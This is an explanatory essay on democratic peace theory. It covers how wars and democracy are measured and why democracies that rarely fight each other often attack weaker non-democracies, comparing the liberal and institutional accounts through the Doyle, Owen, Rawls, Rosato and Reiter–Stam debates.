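# Democratic peace theory and how democracies treat weaker non-democracies

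## What the democratic peace claim says and how it is measured

Democratic peace theory is the branch of political science that studies why elected governments have rarely, if ever, gone to war with each other since they first appeared in the late eighteenth century. The same states have often used force against others. Britain fought the Boer republics of southern Africa, France fought to keep Algeria, the United States fought a long series of wars against American Indian tribes, and democracies have toppled foreign governments, some of them elected. Most of these opponents were much weaker, and most were not democracies. The rival explanations of the democratic peace disagree about why states that rarely fight each other so often attack weaker non-democracies.

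People often confuse three claims about democracy and peace. The dyadic claim is that two democracies rarely or never fight each other (the literature calls a pair of states a dyad). The monadic claim is that democracies are more peaceful than other states toward all states, not just other democracies. The systemic claim is that the more democracies the world contains, the less war there will be.

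If democracies never started a war against anyone, they would never start one against each other. The reverse does not follow, as the political scientist James Lee Ray (2001) pointed out in *Integrating Levels of Analysis in World Politics*. Democracies could keep perfect peace among themselves and still attack autocracies as often as other states do, and a growing number of democracies could even bring more war. Scholars broadly agree on the dyadic claim, which has the best support of the three but does not address how democracies treat non-democracies. The other two claims remain in dispute.

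### From Kant to the first counts

In *Does Democracy Cause Peace?*, Ray (1998) traces the idea to Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay "Perpetual Peace", but warns that Kant did not admire democracy. Kant wanted republics, by which he meant states with private property, legal equality and a representative government with separate powers. The monadic version of the idea, that democracies are more peaceful in general, fared poorly. In 1942 Quincy Wright, who had compiled a large catalogue of wars, judged that democracies' tendencies toward peace and war roughly cancelled out, leaving them about as likely to fight as autocracies.

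Dean Babst (1964), in *Elective Governments*, examined the 116 major wars on Wright's list between 1789 and 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. To qualify, a country needed a legislature and an executive that owed their places to contested elections, a secret ballot, and some freedom of speech and press.

Comparing pairs of states is one way to test whether the absence of war between democracies was luck. Thirty-three independent states took part in World War I, making 528 pairs, of which 72, or about 14 percent, were at war. Ten of the states had elected governments. At the general rate, about six of their 45 pairs would have been at war, but none were. The same calculation for World War II gives about seven expected wars among 91 such pairs, and again there were none. The test is crude because it treats each pair as a separate chance of war, although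 states enter world wars in blocs. For example, a country that sided with Britain was also at peace with France.

Babst also noted that elected governments had fought many wars against autocracies and some against their own colonies, including colonies with elected governments. Babst wrote that this "appears to be a serious weakness with elective governments" but did not pursue the point.

Few specialists noticed the finding until Small and Singer (1976), in *The war-proneness of democratic regimes, 1816-1965*, tried to discredit it. They conceded that democracies had not fought each other, "marginal exceptions" aside. But they had data only on the governments of states at war, so they could compare how long and how bloody the wars were, but not how often each kind of state went to war. Ray remarks that democracies could have been 99 percent less likely to go to war and that comparison would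 not have shown it. Michael Doyle's two articles of 1983 then gave the dyadic claim its modern form. Doyle classified the governments in every interstate war on record, found no war between secure liberal states, and offered an explanation based on their trust in each other and their distrust of all other states.

### How researchers count wars and score governments

A modern study begins with a list of every pair of states in every year. Each pair in a given year is one observation, called a dyad-year. With n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a world of 100 states yields 4,950 observations a year. For each one, the researcher records whether the two states were at war, how democratic each was, and other factors that might affect the odds of war, such as a shared border, the distance between capitals, an alliance, relative strength, and trade. A regression then estimates how the odds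 of war change with democracy when the other factors are held constant.

The lists of dyad-years are long because war is rare. *An Interactive Model of the Democratic Peace* (Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez, 2018) covers 606,056 dyad-years from 1900 to 2000, of which only 583, fewer than one in a thousand, were at war. At that rate, a thousand dyad-years between democracies would include about one at war, so finding none would mean very little. Finding none in ten thousand would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that would be about one in 15,000 if dyad-years were independent. They are not, since a pair at war in 1941 was usually still at war in 1942, and researchers have to correct for this. Choices that look technical can also change what a study covers. Trade figures are missing for 1914–19 and 1939–45, so studies that control for trade lose the years of both world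 wars.

Most of these studies take their data on wars from the Correlates of War project, which Singer and Small founded. Under the project's rules, which Sarkees sets out in *The COW Typology of War*, a war is sustained combat between organized armed forces that kills at least 1,000 of their members within twelve months. The death count includes members who die of wounds or of disease in the war zone, but not civilians. A massacre of prisoners outside combat is not classified as a war.

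The project then sorts wars by who fought whom. An interstate war is one between members of the state system. A state needs sufficient population, territory, independence and diplomatic recognition to be a member. Correlates of War's *Extra StateWars Codebook* (2023) defines an extra-state war as one that a state fights outside its borders against the forces of an entity that is not a member. Such a war is "colonial" if the opponent was already a dependency and "imperial" if it was a people or polity trying to stay independent.

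This division matters for the puzzle because the standard tests of the democratic peace use only interstate wars. They therefore exclude the conquest of peoples whom other governments had refused to recognize as states, including the wars between United States troops and American Indian tribes.

For a long time, even the separate list of extra-state wars was too short. The original rule required the state to lose 1,000 of its own forces a year, because deaths on the other side so often went unrecorded. A campaign in which a colonial army lost 200 soldiers and killed 10,000 fighters therefore did not count as a war. In 1997 the project changed the rule to count deaths on both sides, and Sarkees reports that this added significantly to the number of extra-state wars. The project also moved thirty wars from this list to the list of internal wars, because they took place inside a state's recognized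 territory.

Because wars are so few, many researchers study militarized disputes instead. Gibler and Miller (2023) define these as made up of events in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The events range from verbal threats through blockades and border violations to open clashes. Studying disputes provides many more cases, but both parties must still be recognized states, so France's war in Algeria is missing here too. A covert intervention, in which the sponsor of a coup hides its role, will often appear in neither record.

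Two further problems matter especially for weaker states. First, "peace" in these data means only that no conflict was recorded. Altman and colleagues quote the political scientist Gary Goertz's complaint that this groups the United States and Canada with India and Pakistan in their quiet years, and with Chile and Cameroon, which have hardly any dealings with each other. A weak state that gives way before anyone has to threaten it would also count as being at peace. Second, an ordinary dyad-year records that two states fought but not who attacked, so an autocracy's invasion of a democracy looks the same as a democracy's invasion of an autocracy. Ray therefore recommends directed dyads, which list each pair twice, once for each possible attacker.

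For decades nearly everyone measured democracy with Polity, a dataset that goes back to 1800. Its coders score how a country chooses its executive, what limits the executive faces and how open political competition is. They then subtract the country's autocracy score from its democracy score to get a figure between −10 and +10. According to UCF's *The Polity Project*, a university library guide, the data cover only the institutions of the central government and the groups that act within its authority. An imperial state's score therefore depends largely on how it governs at home.

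Polity's own threshold for democracy is +6, but Altman and colleagues cite a count of 18 ways researchers have used the scale to classify states. A country's classification can also change quickly. The Polity Project gave the United States +5 for 2020, +8 for 2021 and 0 as of January 2025, so the country fell below the threshold twice in five years.

The main alternative is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, which draws on the judgments of more than 2,600 country experts. Its electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers freedom of association, suffrage, free elections, an elected executive and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average of these five components and half is their product, so a country that scores near zero on one cannot fully make up for it with the others. Altman and colleagues used this index to avoid setting a threshold for democracy. They measured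 the average level of democracy in each pair of countries and the gap between the two, and found that war was less likely the higher the average and the smaller the gap. The widest gap they report is between France and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

A study's result can depend on how it measures democracy. In 1992 the political scientist Stuart Bremer reported support for the monadic claim, but when *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* repeated the analysis, that support appeared with some measures and not with others.

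### A world of ten states

A small example shows why the dyadic claim does not imply the monadic one. Take four democracies and six autocracies. They form 45 pairs: 6 democratic, 24 mixed (one democracy and one autocracy) and 15 autocratic. Suppose that democracies never fight each other, and that every state nevertheless fights the same number of wars. Let m be the number of wars that each mixed dyad fights over a century, and r the number that each autocratic dyad fights. A democracy has six autocracies to fight, so its total is 6m. An autocracy can fight five other autocracies and four democracies, so its total is 5r + 4m. If the totals are equal, then

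6m = 5r + 4m, which gives m = 2.5r.

Gleditsch and Hegre (1997) argued in *Peace and Democracy* that if democracies do not fight each other but are no less warlike overall, war must be more likely in a mixed dyad (a democracy and a non-democracy) than between two non-democracies. Suppose a world has four democracies and six non-democracies, every state fights 30 wars, and democracies never fight each other. Mixed dyads must then average five wars each, while dyads of two non-democracies average two. Of the world's 150 wars, 120 are between a democracy and a non-democracy.

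Suppose instead that mixed dyads fight as often as autocratic ones, so that m = r. A democracy then fights 6r wars and an autocracy 9r. The monadic claim is true, because democracies fight a third fewer wars, even though they fight autocracies as often as autocracies fight each other. A low overall rate of war therefore doesn't show that democracies are less dangerous to non-democracies. That depends on how often mixed dyads fight compared with autocratic ones, and on who attacks.

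The systemic claim can fail among the same ten states if the number of democracies grows while the rates stay at five wars for each mixed dyad, two for each autocratic dyad and none for each democratic dyad.

| Democracies among the ten states | Mixed dyads | Autocratic dyads | Wars in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 16 | 28 | 136 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 150 |
| 6 | 24 | 6 | 132 |
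| 8 | 16 | 1 | 82 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

War becomes more common until four states are democratic, and it does not drop below its starting level until eight are. Gleditsch and Hegre derived a curve of this shape, but the historical studies that Ray reviews disagree. One found that a larger share of democracies may lead to more conflict. Another found no such curve but a pacifying effect that grew over time, and a third got a different answer for almost every region and period it tried. Ray doubts that world totals can settle the matter, because they do not show which kinds of states fought.

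### Four accounts of the record

There are four competing explanations for why democracies have kept peace with each other and so often fought non-democracies. The liberal account is that democracies trust governments that answer to their own citizens and distrust those that do not. The institutional account is that elected leaders avoid wars they might lose because they want to stay in office, and that a weak state is a safer opponent than another democracy. The power account is that alliances against common enemies, and later American dominance, kept democracies from fighting each other, and that their form of government mattered little. The imperial account is that the peace and the conquests were parts of one order, in which liberal states settled quarrels peacefully with those they regarded as equals and ruled the rest.

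## The liberal view that democracies trust each other and distrust other states

The liberal account traces both the peace among democracies and how they treat non-democracies to the belief that a government has authority only if the people it governs consent to it. Citizens who believe this have a reason to respect other governments that rest on consent, but not dictatorships. The best-known version of the account is Doyle's (1983) *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs*, whose first part explains the peace among liberal states and whose second part explains their conduct toward other states.

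"Liberal" here overlaps closely with "democratic". Doyle counts a state as liberal if it has private property and markets, freedom from outside control, legal rights for its citizens, and an elected legislature with a real say in policy. By this definition, there were three liberal regimes in the late eighteenth century and 49 between 1945 and about 1980.

### Kant's three conditions

Kant wrote "Perpetual Peace" in the form of a treaty, with three "definitive articles" that all states would eventually accept. The first requires every state to have a republican constitution. The second sets up a federation of free states, or "pacific union", which grows as more states become republics. Kant meant this union to be a lasting agreement not to fight rather than a world state, which he thought would probably end in despotism. The third gives foreigners a right of hospitality. They may visit another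 country and offer to trade without meeting hostility, but they have no right to settle there or to conquer or plunder it.

In Doyle's reading, each article supplies a cause of peace. Republics are cautious about war because the citizens who must consent to it would also bear its burdens. The institutional account builds on this point. The federation rests on mutual respect. Hospitality leads to trade, which gives each side something to lose, and markets also keep governments from being blamed whenever a foreign competitor succeeds. None of these causes is enough alone. If caution were enough, republics would be peaceful toward everyone, but Doyle thinks they are as warlike as other states toward non-liberal ones.

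The difference comes from respect for individuals' right to govern themselves. A representative government exercises that right on its citizens' behalf, so coercing the government also violates their liberty. Citizens of a republic presume that other republics also govern by consent and that their claims deserve accommodation. A free press on both sides lets citizens check this presumption, and each dispute the republics settle makes the next one easier to settle.

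Doyle points to Britain and the United States, which negotiated the Canadian border and did not go to war when the United States later replaced Britain as the leading naval power. He also cites Italy, which had an alliance with Germany and Austria but joined Britain and France in 1915. Doyle sees this as a liberal state avoiding war with other liberal states, but the example is more doubtful because the Allies had also promised Italy Austrian territory.

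### How the same principles produce distrust

Doyle (1983), in *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs, Part 2*, traces liberal distrust of non-democracies to the idea that a state's right to independence comes from the consent of its citizens. A government that rules by force cannot claim that right. Liberals see such a government as permanently at war with its own people and conclude that it will attack others. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, said of fascist states in 1944 that "their very nature requires them to be aggressive". Such a belief is hard to change with evidence. During the Cold War, Americans could take a Soviet refusal to negotiate as proof of a plot, and an offer to negotiate as proof of a more sophisticated plot.

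The other two causes of peace also stop working. Governments restrict trade with states they distrust, so they have little trade to offset a quarrel. Elections and divided powers let lobbies and ambitious candidates press for confrontation, and no one on the other side has enough public trust to be worth defending.

Doyle grants that the suspicion was sometimes right, as with Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, but objects to how liberals reach it. In 1907 Eyre Crowe, a British Foreign Office official, wrote a memorandum against further concessions to Germany. He based his argument on the erratic and domineering spirit of German policy, which matched the Kaiser's character. He did not show that Germany was pushier than France, or that it had more potential to dominate the world than the United States.

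### Strong opponents and weak ones

Doyle uses David Hume's phrase "imprudent vehemence" for the habit of turning conflicts of interest into crusades. The kind of damage this habit does depends on how strong the opponent is.

Liberal governments mostly miss chances to bargain when they face a powerful state. The United States took ten years to exploit the split between China and the Soviet Union. When Yugoslavia broke with Moscow in 1948, the United States helped it with trade and loans but, by Yugoslav accounts, also took advantage of the break to press it over territory and old debts. Soviet nuclear weapons limited the damage because they made caution necessary, whatever Americans thought of communism.

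Weak states have no such protection, and Doyle judges the liberal record toward them to be worse in many respects. Liberal governments must choose between respecting a dictatorship's independence, which means ignoring what it does to its people, and acting for the people, which means overriding that independence. They alternate between the two, but they intervene more often because they already doubt that the dictatorship is legitimate.

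In the nineteenth century, intervention often began as an effort to protect somebody's rights. European settlers drove off the game that hunting peoples lived on, those peoples fought back, and the settlers called for imperial troops to defend their lives and property. Britain's campaign against the slave trade destabilized the West African oligarchies that had depended on it, and merchants who brought other trade then wanted protection too. Once an empire was in place, its officials feared disorder or a rival power moving in, so they suppressed local liberals who asked for self-government.

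Cold War governments faced a similar choice. After conspirators killed Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, President Kennedy listed the possible successors in order of preference: a decent democracy, more of the Trujillo regime, or a government like Castro's. Kennedy thought the United States should aim for democracy but could not give up on the dictatorship until it was sure of avoiding a Castro. He ranked the outcomes by liberal principles and was still willing to support a dictator. Intervention sometimes created liberal states, most notably in Germany and Japan after 1945, though Doyle attributes this partly to unusual conditions, such as a liberal majority that the old regime had suppressed.

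Any great power might have intervened as the United States did, whether or not it was liberal. Doyle argues that liberalism mattered because American leaders justified these interventions as a defense of freedom and private enterprise, and because some of them made little strategic sense. In his view, fighting communists in China, Korea and Vietnam pushed them closer to Moscow when the United States might have drawn them away. This evidence is suggestive at best, since leaders give attractive reasons in public whatever their motives, and a strategy can fail even when ideology did not drive it. Doyle concedes that liberal and strategic motives cannot be clearly separated while the main rival is a communist superpower, and claims only that liberalism made intervention against weak states more likely.

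### Who counts as a fellow democracy

The mechanism works only if liberals in one country believe that the other country is liberal. Liberal states often fail to recognize one another, according to *How Liberalism Produces Democratic Peace* (Owen, 1994), which draws on twelve crises between the United States and other countries from the 1790s to World War I.

Owen also starts from self-interest, whereas Doyle starts from justice. Liberals think that all people want safety and prosperity, that free people will choose governments that pursue these aims, and that such governments therefore want peace. They think a despot may want conquest or plunder. Ordinary citizens usually ignore foreign policy, so leaders who do not share these beliefs can get into a crisis with another democracy. When war threatens, the public pays attention. Liberal politicians and journalists campaign against the war,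 and the leaders back down because they fear losing the next election. The same pressure can push reluctant leaders into war with a state that liberals consider despotic, as Owen thinks it did with Spain in 1898.

The crisis of 1798 shows that perceptions of another state's government can be badly wrong. France had been seizing American merchant ships, and its government had tried to extort money from three American envoys. President John Adams drafted a message asking Congress to declare war but never sent it, because he lacked the votes. Thomas Jefferson's Republicans refused to fight a "sister republic", and the United States and France fought only a limited naval conflict. Yet France was not a liberal democracy by Owen's definition, since members of its executive had used coups to expel elected opponents. In 1923 the French made the opposite mistake about Germany. It had a liberal constitution,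 but they saw a nation that had recently fought them and was failing to pay reparations.

An obvious worry is that people call a foreign government democratic when they want peace with it and despotic when they want war. Americans began calling Stalin "Uncle Joe" once they needed the Soviet Union against Hitler. Owen therefore proposes a test: liberals should not change their view of a state during a crisis unless its institutions change. The Republicans of 1798 pass this test, having supported the French Revolution since 1789. But the rival Federalists had turned against France by 1793, so Americans disagreed along party lines about the same government. Some of the other evidence is thin. Owen takes a letter of 1810 as a sign that Jefferson still trusted Napoleon, but in it Jefferson hoped for "the Cyclops' boon of being the last devoured", which reads more like a bitter joke. Because the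 theory came out of these same crises, Owen presents them as illustrations of it, not as a test.

Owen writes that liberal democracies usually leave despotic states alone because the burden of changing them would be too great, often because those states are too powerful. Under the theory, a weak state therefore cannot count on being left alone, and it cannot count on its elections to protect it unless foreign liberals recognize them as genuine.

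### Norms of compromise

Another version of the liberal account relies on habit more than on judgments about legitimacy. As Mousseau (2002) summarizes it, leaders who rose to power through negotiation, compromise and law keep using these methods with each other abroad. Maoz and Russett (1993), in *Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace, 1946-1986*, reduce the argument to two assumptions. The first is that states carry their domestic norms into foreign policy as far as they can. The second is that non-democratic norms prevail when they clash with democratic ones, because a state that keeps offering compromise to an opponent who uses force may not survive. Two democracies can therefore bargain, but a democracy facing an autocracy has to adopt the autocracy's methods.

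To compare norms with institutions, Maoz and Russett studied pairs of states that included at least one major power or shared a border, directly or through a colony. They measured norms by how long each regime had lasted and how little domestic political violence it had. They measured institutional constraints by factors such as limits on the executive. The two explanations make opposite predictions when a pair has strong norms but weak constraints, or the reverse. The table gives the share of dyad-years with a militarized dispute in each case.

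| Measure of norms | Weak norms, strong constraints | Strong norms, weak constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the regime | 2.89% | 2.11% |
| Political executions | 5.71% | 2.27% |
| Domestic conflict | 3.96% | 1.97% |

Pairs of states with strong norms had fewer disputes on every measure. Across 30 comparisons of norms and constraints, including some that covered only wars, norms did significantly better in 16 and constraints in one. The difference was mostly in whether disputes arose at all, and there was much less sign of it for war.

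These measures may not capture democratic norms. A dictatorship that has lasted forty years scores well on age, and one that has frightened its opponents into silence may also score well on executions because it carries out very few. The results might show only that stable countries have fewer disputes.

The norms argument has a bigger problem with mixed dyads. Maoz and Russett expect disputes in mixed dyads to turn into war less often than disputes between two non-democracies. But they also accept that democracies fight about as often as other states. As the example of ten states showed, this means mixed dyads must have more wars than pairs of non-democracies. Mixed dyads would therefore have to get into many more disputes, and the norms argument does not explain why they would.

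Sebastian Rosato (2003), in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory*, attacked the assumption that democracies carry their norms abroad. Britain, France and other democracies fought colonial wars that were neither self-defense nor attempts to spread liberal values, then ruled the people they conquered without their consent. Rosato also argued that democracies have shown each other little trust or respect when important interests were at stake, citing American covert action against elected governments.

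David Kinsella (2005), in *No Rest for the Democratic Peace*, replied that the theory concerns relations between democracies, so wars against peoples without democratic governments do not refute it. Doyle (2005), in *Three Pillars of the Liberal Peace*, objected that Rosato had tested the parts of the theory separately. He argued that representation, respect for rights and economic interdependence produce peace only in combination. He had already made that point about Kant's three definitive articles in the first part of his 1983 paper.

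These replies protect the dyadic claim from the evidence of colonial wars, but they do not explain those wars. Maoz and Russett argue that democracies abandon compromise because they fear for their survival. Few of the peoples that Britain and France conquered could threaten either country's survival, so if norms failed there, fear was not usually the reason. Doyle's explanation fits better, which is that the conquerors did not regard these peoples as having a government whose independence they had to respect.

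### The case for toleration

Liberal principles do not have to lead to hostility. Kant was scornful of "primitive" peoples and of raiders on the Barbary Coast, but he thought conquering them was just as wrong as what they did to foreigners. His treaty also forbids states to interfere by force in each other's government. Doyle recommends extending this protection to non-liberal governments, while using trade, aid and diplomacy to favor those that treat their people better. The Kant scholar Georg Cavallar goes further and calls dividing the world into liberal and illiberal states a "fallacy of essentialism". On this reading, Kant's contrast between republics and despotisms belongs to an ideal theory of rights and was not meant for sorting actual countries.

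John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999) gives the fullest liberal argument for toleration. Rawls accepts Doyle's finding about peace among liberal democracies but asks these democracies to accept some non-liberal societies, which he calls "decent", as equals. A decent people has no aggressive aims and pursues its interests through diplomacy and trade. Its law protects basic human rights, including life and the means of subsistence, freedom from slavery and forced labor, some liberty of conscience, personal property, and the right to have similar cases treated alike. The law must also impose duties that people can recognize as moral obligations, not just as commands backed by force, and judges and officials must sincerely believe that the law serves a common idea of justice. A decent people need not hold elections, but it must consult its members through groups that represent them, allow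 dissent, and give dissenters a serious answer.

Rawls's example is an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan. Only Muslims can hold its highest offices, but it tolerates other religions and encourages their members to take part in public life. Rawls argues that liberal peoples should not impose sanctions on such a country, and that their governments should not even offer it subsidies to become more liberal. He argues partly by analogy with a liberal state, which does not require its own citizens to hold liberal views about everything. He also thinks that a decent people is more likely to reform if others treat it with respect.

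A country whose absolute ruler respects human rights and threatens nobody still does not qualify as decent if its people have no say in government, but it keeps its right of self-defense. "Outlaw states", which are aggressive or violate human rights, have no claim to toleration, and in grave cases others may intervene by force.

The disagreement is about the source of a state's right to independence. If that right comes only from the consent of individual citizens, Kazanistan does not have it, and a liberal can reasonably ask what toleration does for a citizen whose religion bars her from high office. Rawls thinks that a people with a decent legal order has a claim to respect even without liberal consent. His standard would protect many more states than one that requires free elections. But Rawls describes how liberal peoples should behave, and Kant's condemnation of conquest did not stop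 liberal states from conquering. A government that wants to intervene can also usually find grounds for calling its target an outlaw, which is the same weakness that Owen's critics found in the word "despotic".

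## The institutional view that elected leaders avoid wars they might lose

The institutional account explains leaders' choices by their wish to stay in office, who can remove them, and what those people would lose in a war. It does not depend on whether the citizens of one country approve of another's government. The idea goes back to Kant, who argued that republics are cautious because the citizens who must consent to a war also have to fight it, pay for it with their own property, repair the damage and take on a debt they may never pay off. A monarch who owns the state, Kant wrote, loses nothing, not even his banquets and hunts, so he can start a war for trivial reasons, "as if it were a sort of pleasant outing", and leave his diplomats to justify it.

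### When voters accept a war

A simple rule captures the argument. Let p be the chance of victory, B what victory is worth to voters, and C what the war costs them, win or lose. Voters accept the war if

pB − C > 0.

Suppose victory is worth 10. Against a weak state, voters have a 95 percent chance of winning and would suffer losses of 2, so the war is worth 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5 to them and they accept it. Against an equal, the chance is 50 percent and the losses are 8, so the war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3 and they refuse it. Kant's monarch, who bears almost none of the losses, would expect to gain about 5 from the war against an equal and would fight it.

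The rule restrains a republic from attacking opponents that can hurt it, but does little to protect a weak state. Even if the prize fell from 10 to 3, voters would still gain by attacking the weak state, since 0.95 × 3 − 2 = 0.85. The calculation does not include the harm to people on the other side. Anything that lowers C, such as replacing soldiers with machines, weakens the restraint further.

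Fearon (2008), in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, treats conquest as a way of gaining taxpayers. Conquered land is worth more to voters if they can tax its people heavily than if they feel bound to give those people equal rights. If voters in two democracies both feel bound to do so, the countries have little economic reason to conquer each other.

The same commitment could protect a weak autocracy. If B fell to 1, attacking the weak state in the example would be worth 0.95 × 1 − 2 = −1.05. But Britain and France did not give equal rights to most of the people they colonized, so their voters had no such reason to hold back. The protection also comes from a norm about how to treat conquered people, not from elections themselves, and voters may not hold that norm.

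### Why a leader with many supporters fights harder

Leaders usually decide whether to go to war, and they may want something different from what voters want. In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) model leaders' incentives using two groups. The "selectorate" is everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader, and the "winning coalition" is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a two-party parliamentary system, a prime minister needs just over half of the seats, and each seat takes just over half of the votes in a district, so the support of about a quarter of the voters can be enough. A dictator may need only a few generals and party officials.

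A leader can keep supporters loyal with private rewards, such as money and jobs, or with things that benefit everyone, such as victory in war. Unlike the benefit of victory, each supporter's share of private rewards shrinks as the number of supporters grows, because the leader has to divide the rewards among more people.

Suppose a leader at war has 100 units to spend, and spending them on the war would raise each supporter's expected gain by 0.3 by making victory more likely. With 10 supporters, the leader could pay each of them 10, which is far more than 0.3, so the leader does that instead of spending the money on the war. With 10,000 supporters, the payment would be only 0.01 each, so the leader spends the money on the war. The choice changes at about 333 supporters, when each one's share of the 100 units would be 0.3.

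Democratic leaders therefore fight harder once they are at war. They also have more to lose from defeat, because they cannot buy back enough supporters afterwards. Suppose that a state's chance of victory equals its share of the two sides' combined effort. Suppose also that democracies put 90 percent of their resources into a war, autocracies put in 30 percent, and a democratic leader starts a war only if the chance of victory is at least 70 percent. The table shows the choices of a large democracy with 100 units of resources.

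| Opponent | Opponent's resources | Opponent's war effort | Large democracy's chance of victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large democracy | 100 | 90 | 50% |
| Large autocracy | 100 | 30 | 75% |
| Small democracy | 20 | 18 | 83% |
| Small autocracy | 20 | 6 | 94% |

The large democracy leaves its equal alone but is willing to attack any of the other three. Two large autocracies would also each have a 50 percent chance of winning, but either might still attack, because an autocrat who loses can often still pay the few supporters needed to stay in power.

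Elections make the small democracy a harder target, but not hard enough to deter the large one. The two may still avoid war, because the small state's leader expects to lose the war and then office, and so has good reason to give in first. Researchers would then record peace between two democracies, although one had coerced the other.

According to the course notes *Selectorate theory*, the model does not require democracies to respect anyone, so its creators could offer it as an explanation for the colonial conquests and covert operations that are hard to explain with the norms argument.

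The model also implies that a democracy that wants a weak state to follow its wishes may find a dictator easier to work with than an elected government. An autocrat defeated by a democracy can adopt the policies the victor wants and stay in power, as long as he has enough money left to pay a small coalition. An elected leader who adopted the same policies would have to answer to a large part of the public.

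A later test of the model covered up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. Leaders with large coalitions were more reluctant to fight wars unless the odds of victory were overwhelming, but they were less selective about disputes short of war. Leaders with small coalitions were not selective in this way about either wars or lesser disputes.

The claim that large coalitions make leaders try harder has less support. Goldsmith (2007), in *Defense effort and institutional theories of democratic peace and victory*, found little evidence that large coalitions increase a country's defense effort. Limits on the executive's power, however, were associated with greater effort during war.

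### Do democracies win the wars they start?

If elected leaders choose their wars carefully, they should win most of the wars they start. *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* (Reiter and Stam, 1998) compared this explanation with the idea that democracies fight better. Better fighting should help a democracy whether it attacks or defends, while careful choice should help it mainly in the wars it starts.

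In *Democracies at War* (2002), Reiter and Stam reported that democracies had won about 80 percent of their wars. Democracies won 93 percent of the wars they started, compared with 60 percent for dictatorships. Reiter set out the reasons again in *Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (Ball, Reiter and colleagues, 2011), a debate with two critics. An elected leader who loses a war is likely to lose office, while an autocrat can use repression to stay in power. Elected leaders also get better information, because the press can criticize their plans and officers promoted on merit can give them bad news.

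Democracies would win just as often if they attacked only opponents they could easily beat, so their record of victories is not evidence of restraint toward weak states. Reiter himself cites research showing that democracies become more likely to start a conflict as the balance of power shifts in their favor.

The victory rates leave out wars that ended in a draw. A country with nine wins, one loss and five draws has won 90 percent of the wars that had a winner, but only 60 percent of all its wars. When Downes (2009) included draws in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies*, he found that democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win, either as attackers or as targets. Draws belong in the test because a leader who fears the voters should also want to avoid a long, damaging stalemate. Reiter and Stam replied to Downes in *Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War*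 (2009).

Downes counts the Vietnam War among the missing draws. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson's senior officials expected escalation to bring a long, costly stalemate, but Johnson escalated anyway because he believed that pulling out would cause a political backlash and destroy the Great Society, his program of domestic reforms. The rule pB − C leaves out this motive because it assumes that a leader loses nothing by choosing peace. If backing down is worth −4 to a leader, even the war against an equal, worth −3, is the better choice.

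Reiter replied that the Vietnam War had public support and that Americans thought the stakes were high enough to justify poor odds. Downes pointed to polls from the months before the bombing of North Vietnam began, which showed support for everything from escalation to withdrawal. But Downes does not claim such cases are common, so Vietnam is evidence that electoral pressure can push leaders into a bad war, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

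In the 2011 exchange, Downes also identifies a contradiction in the theory. If voters judge leaders by how a war ends, leaders should start wars they expect to win. But if what matters to voters is whether the public wanted the war at the start, leaders should start popular wars, even when the odds are poor. Reiter and Stam describe voters as judging leaders by this initial public support, but they test the theory by counting victories.

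Leaders can also create the support they need for a war. Downes cites research on how Franklin Roosevelt used deception to win support for intervention in World War II and how the Bush administration manipulated the debate over invading Iraq in 2003. Reiter grants that secrecy is a problem for the theory. A government may have to plan an attack in secret to keep its military advantage, but it then loses the open debate that might have exposed a bad plan.

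### Rosato's tests of the institutional account

In a 2003 article, Rosato examined several steps in the institutional account, including whether voters punish leaders for failure in war. Rosato used the political scientist Hein Goemans's data on what happened to leaders after wars. Elected leaders who lost were more likely than autocrats to be out of office afterwards, but the data included only four of them, which Rosato thought too few for a firm conclusion. Autocrats also risked exile, prison or death. Rosato saw little evidence that elected leaders had more to fear overall from lost or costly wars.

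Rosato then asked whether the public restrains leaders. Like Doyle, he noted that a general dislike of war would make democracies peaceful toward everyone. In most wars, only a small part of the population suffers the heaviest losses. Nationalism can make citizens willing to fight, and leaders can shape public opinion as well as follow it.

The pB − C rule partly resolves this criticism, because voters who care about their losses could still support a war against a weak opponent if C is small. But under this rule, it matters more that the losses are shared unequally. If soldiers come from 1 percent of families, C may be close to zero for most other voters, who are then in much the same position as Kant's monarch.

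Another institutional argument is that democracies mobilize slowly. Their leaders have to debate a war in public and win support for it, which gives diplomats time to settle the dispute and removes the fear of a surprise attack. Rosato replied that democratic governments can act quickly and in secret. Israel opened the wars of 1956 and 1967 with surprise attacks, and American presidents have often used force without a vote in Congress, as in Venezuela in 2026.

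Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005), in *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace*, objected that such examples cannot refute a claim about probabilities. They imagine 500 crises in which democracies make their intentions credible only 50 times. The other 450 would not show that democracy had no effect on those 50. Testing the claim would require comparing how often war occurs with and without the supposed cause, holding other causes fixed.

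They also argued that Rosato had misread the four defeated leaders. If elected leaders know they will probably lose office after losing a war, they will avoid most wars they might lose, so very few of them will appear in a list of defeated leaders. Those who do will mostly have miscalculated, and voters will remove them. The institutional account therefore predicts both few democratic losers and a high rate of removal among them, which is what Rosato found.

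This is a good answer to the complaint that there were too few cases, but Slantchev and colleagues overstate the evidence when they call it overwhelming. Four cases are too few to give a reliable estimate of the true rate of removal. If every defeated leader, elected or not, had an even chance of losing office, at least three of four would lose it 31 percent of the time. Democracies might also lose few wars because they are richer or have stronger allies. To show that fear of the voters is the reason, researchers would need evidence about wars that leaders considered but decided not to fight.

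### Legislatures, courts and civil society

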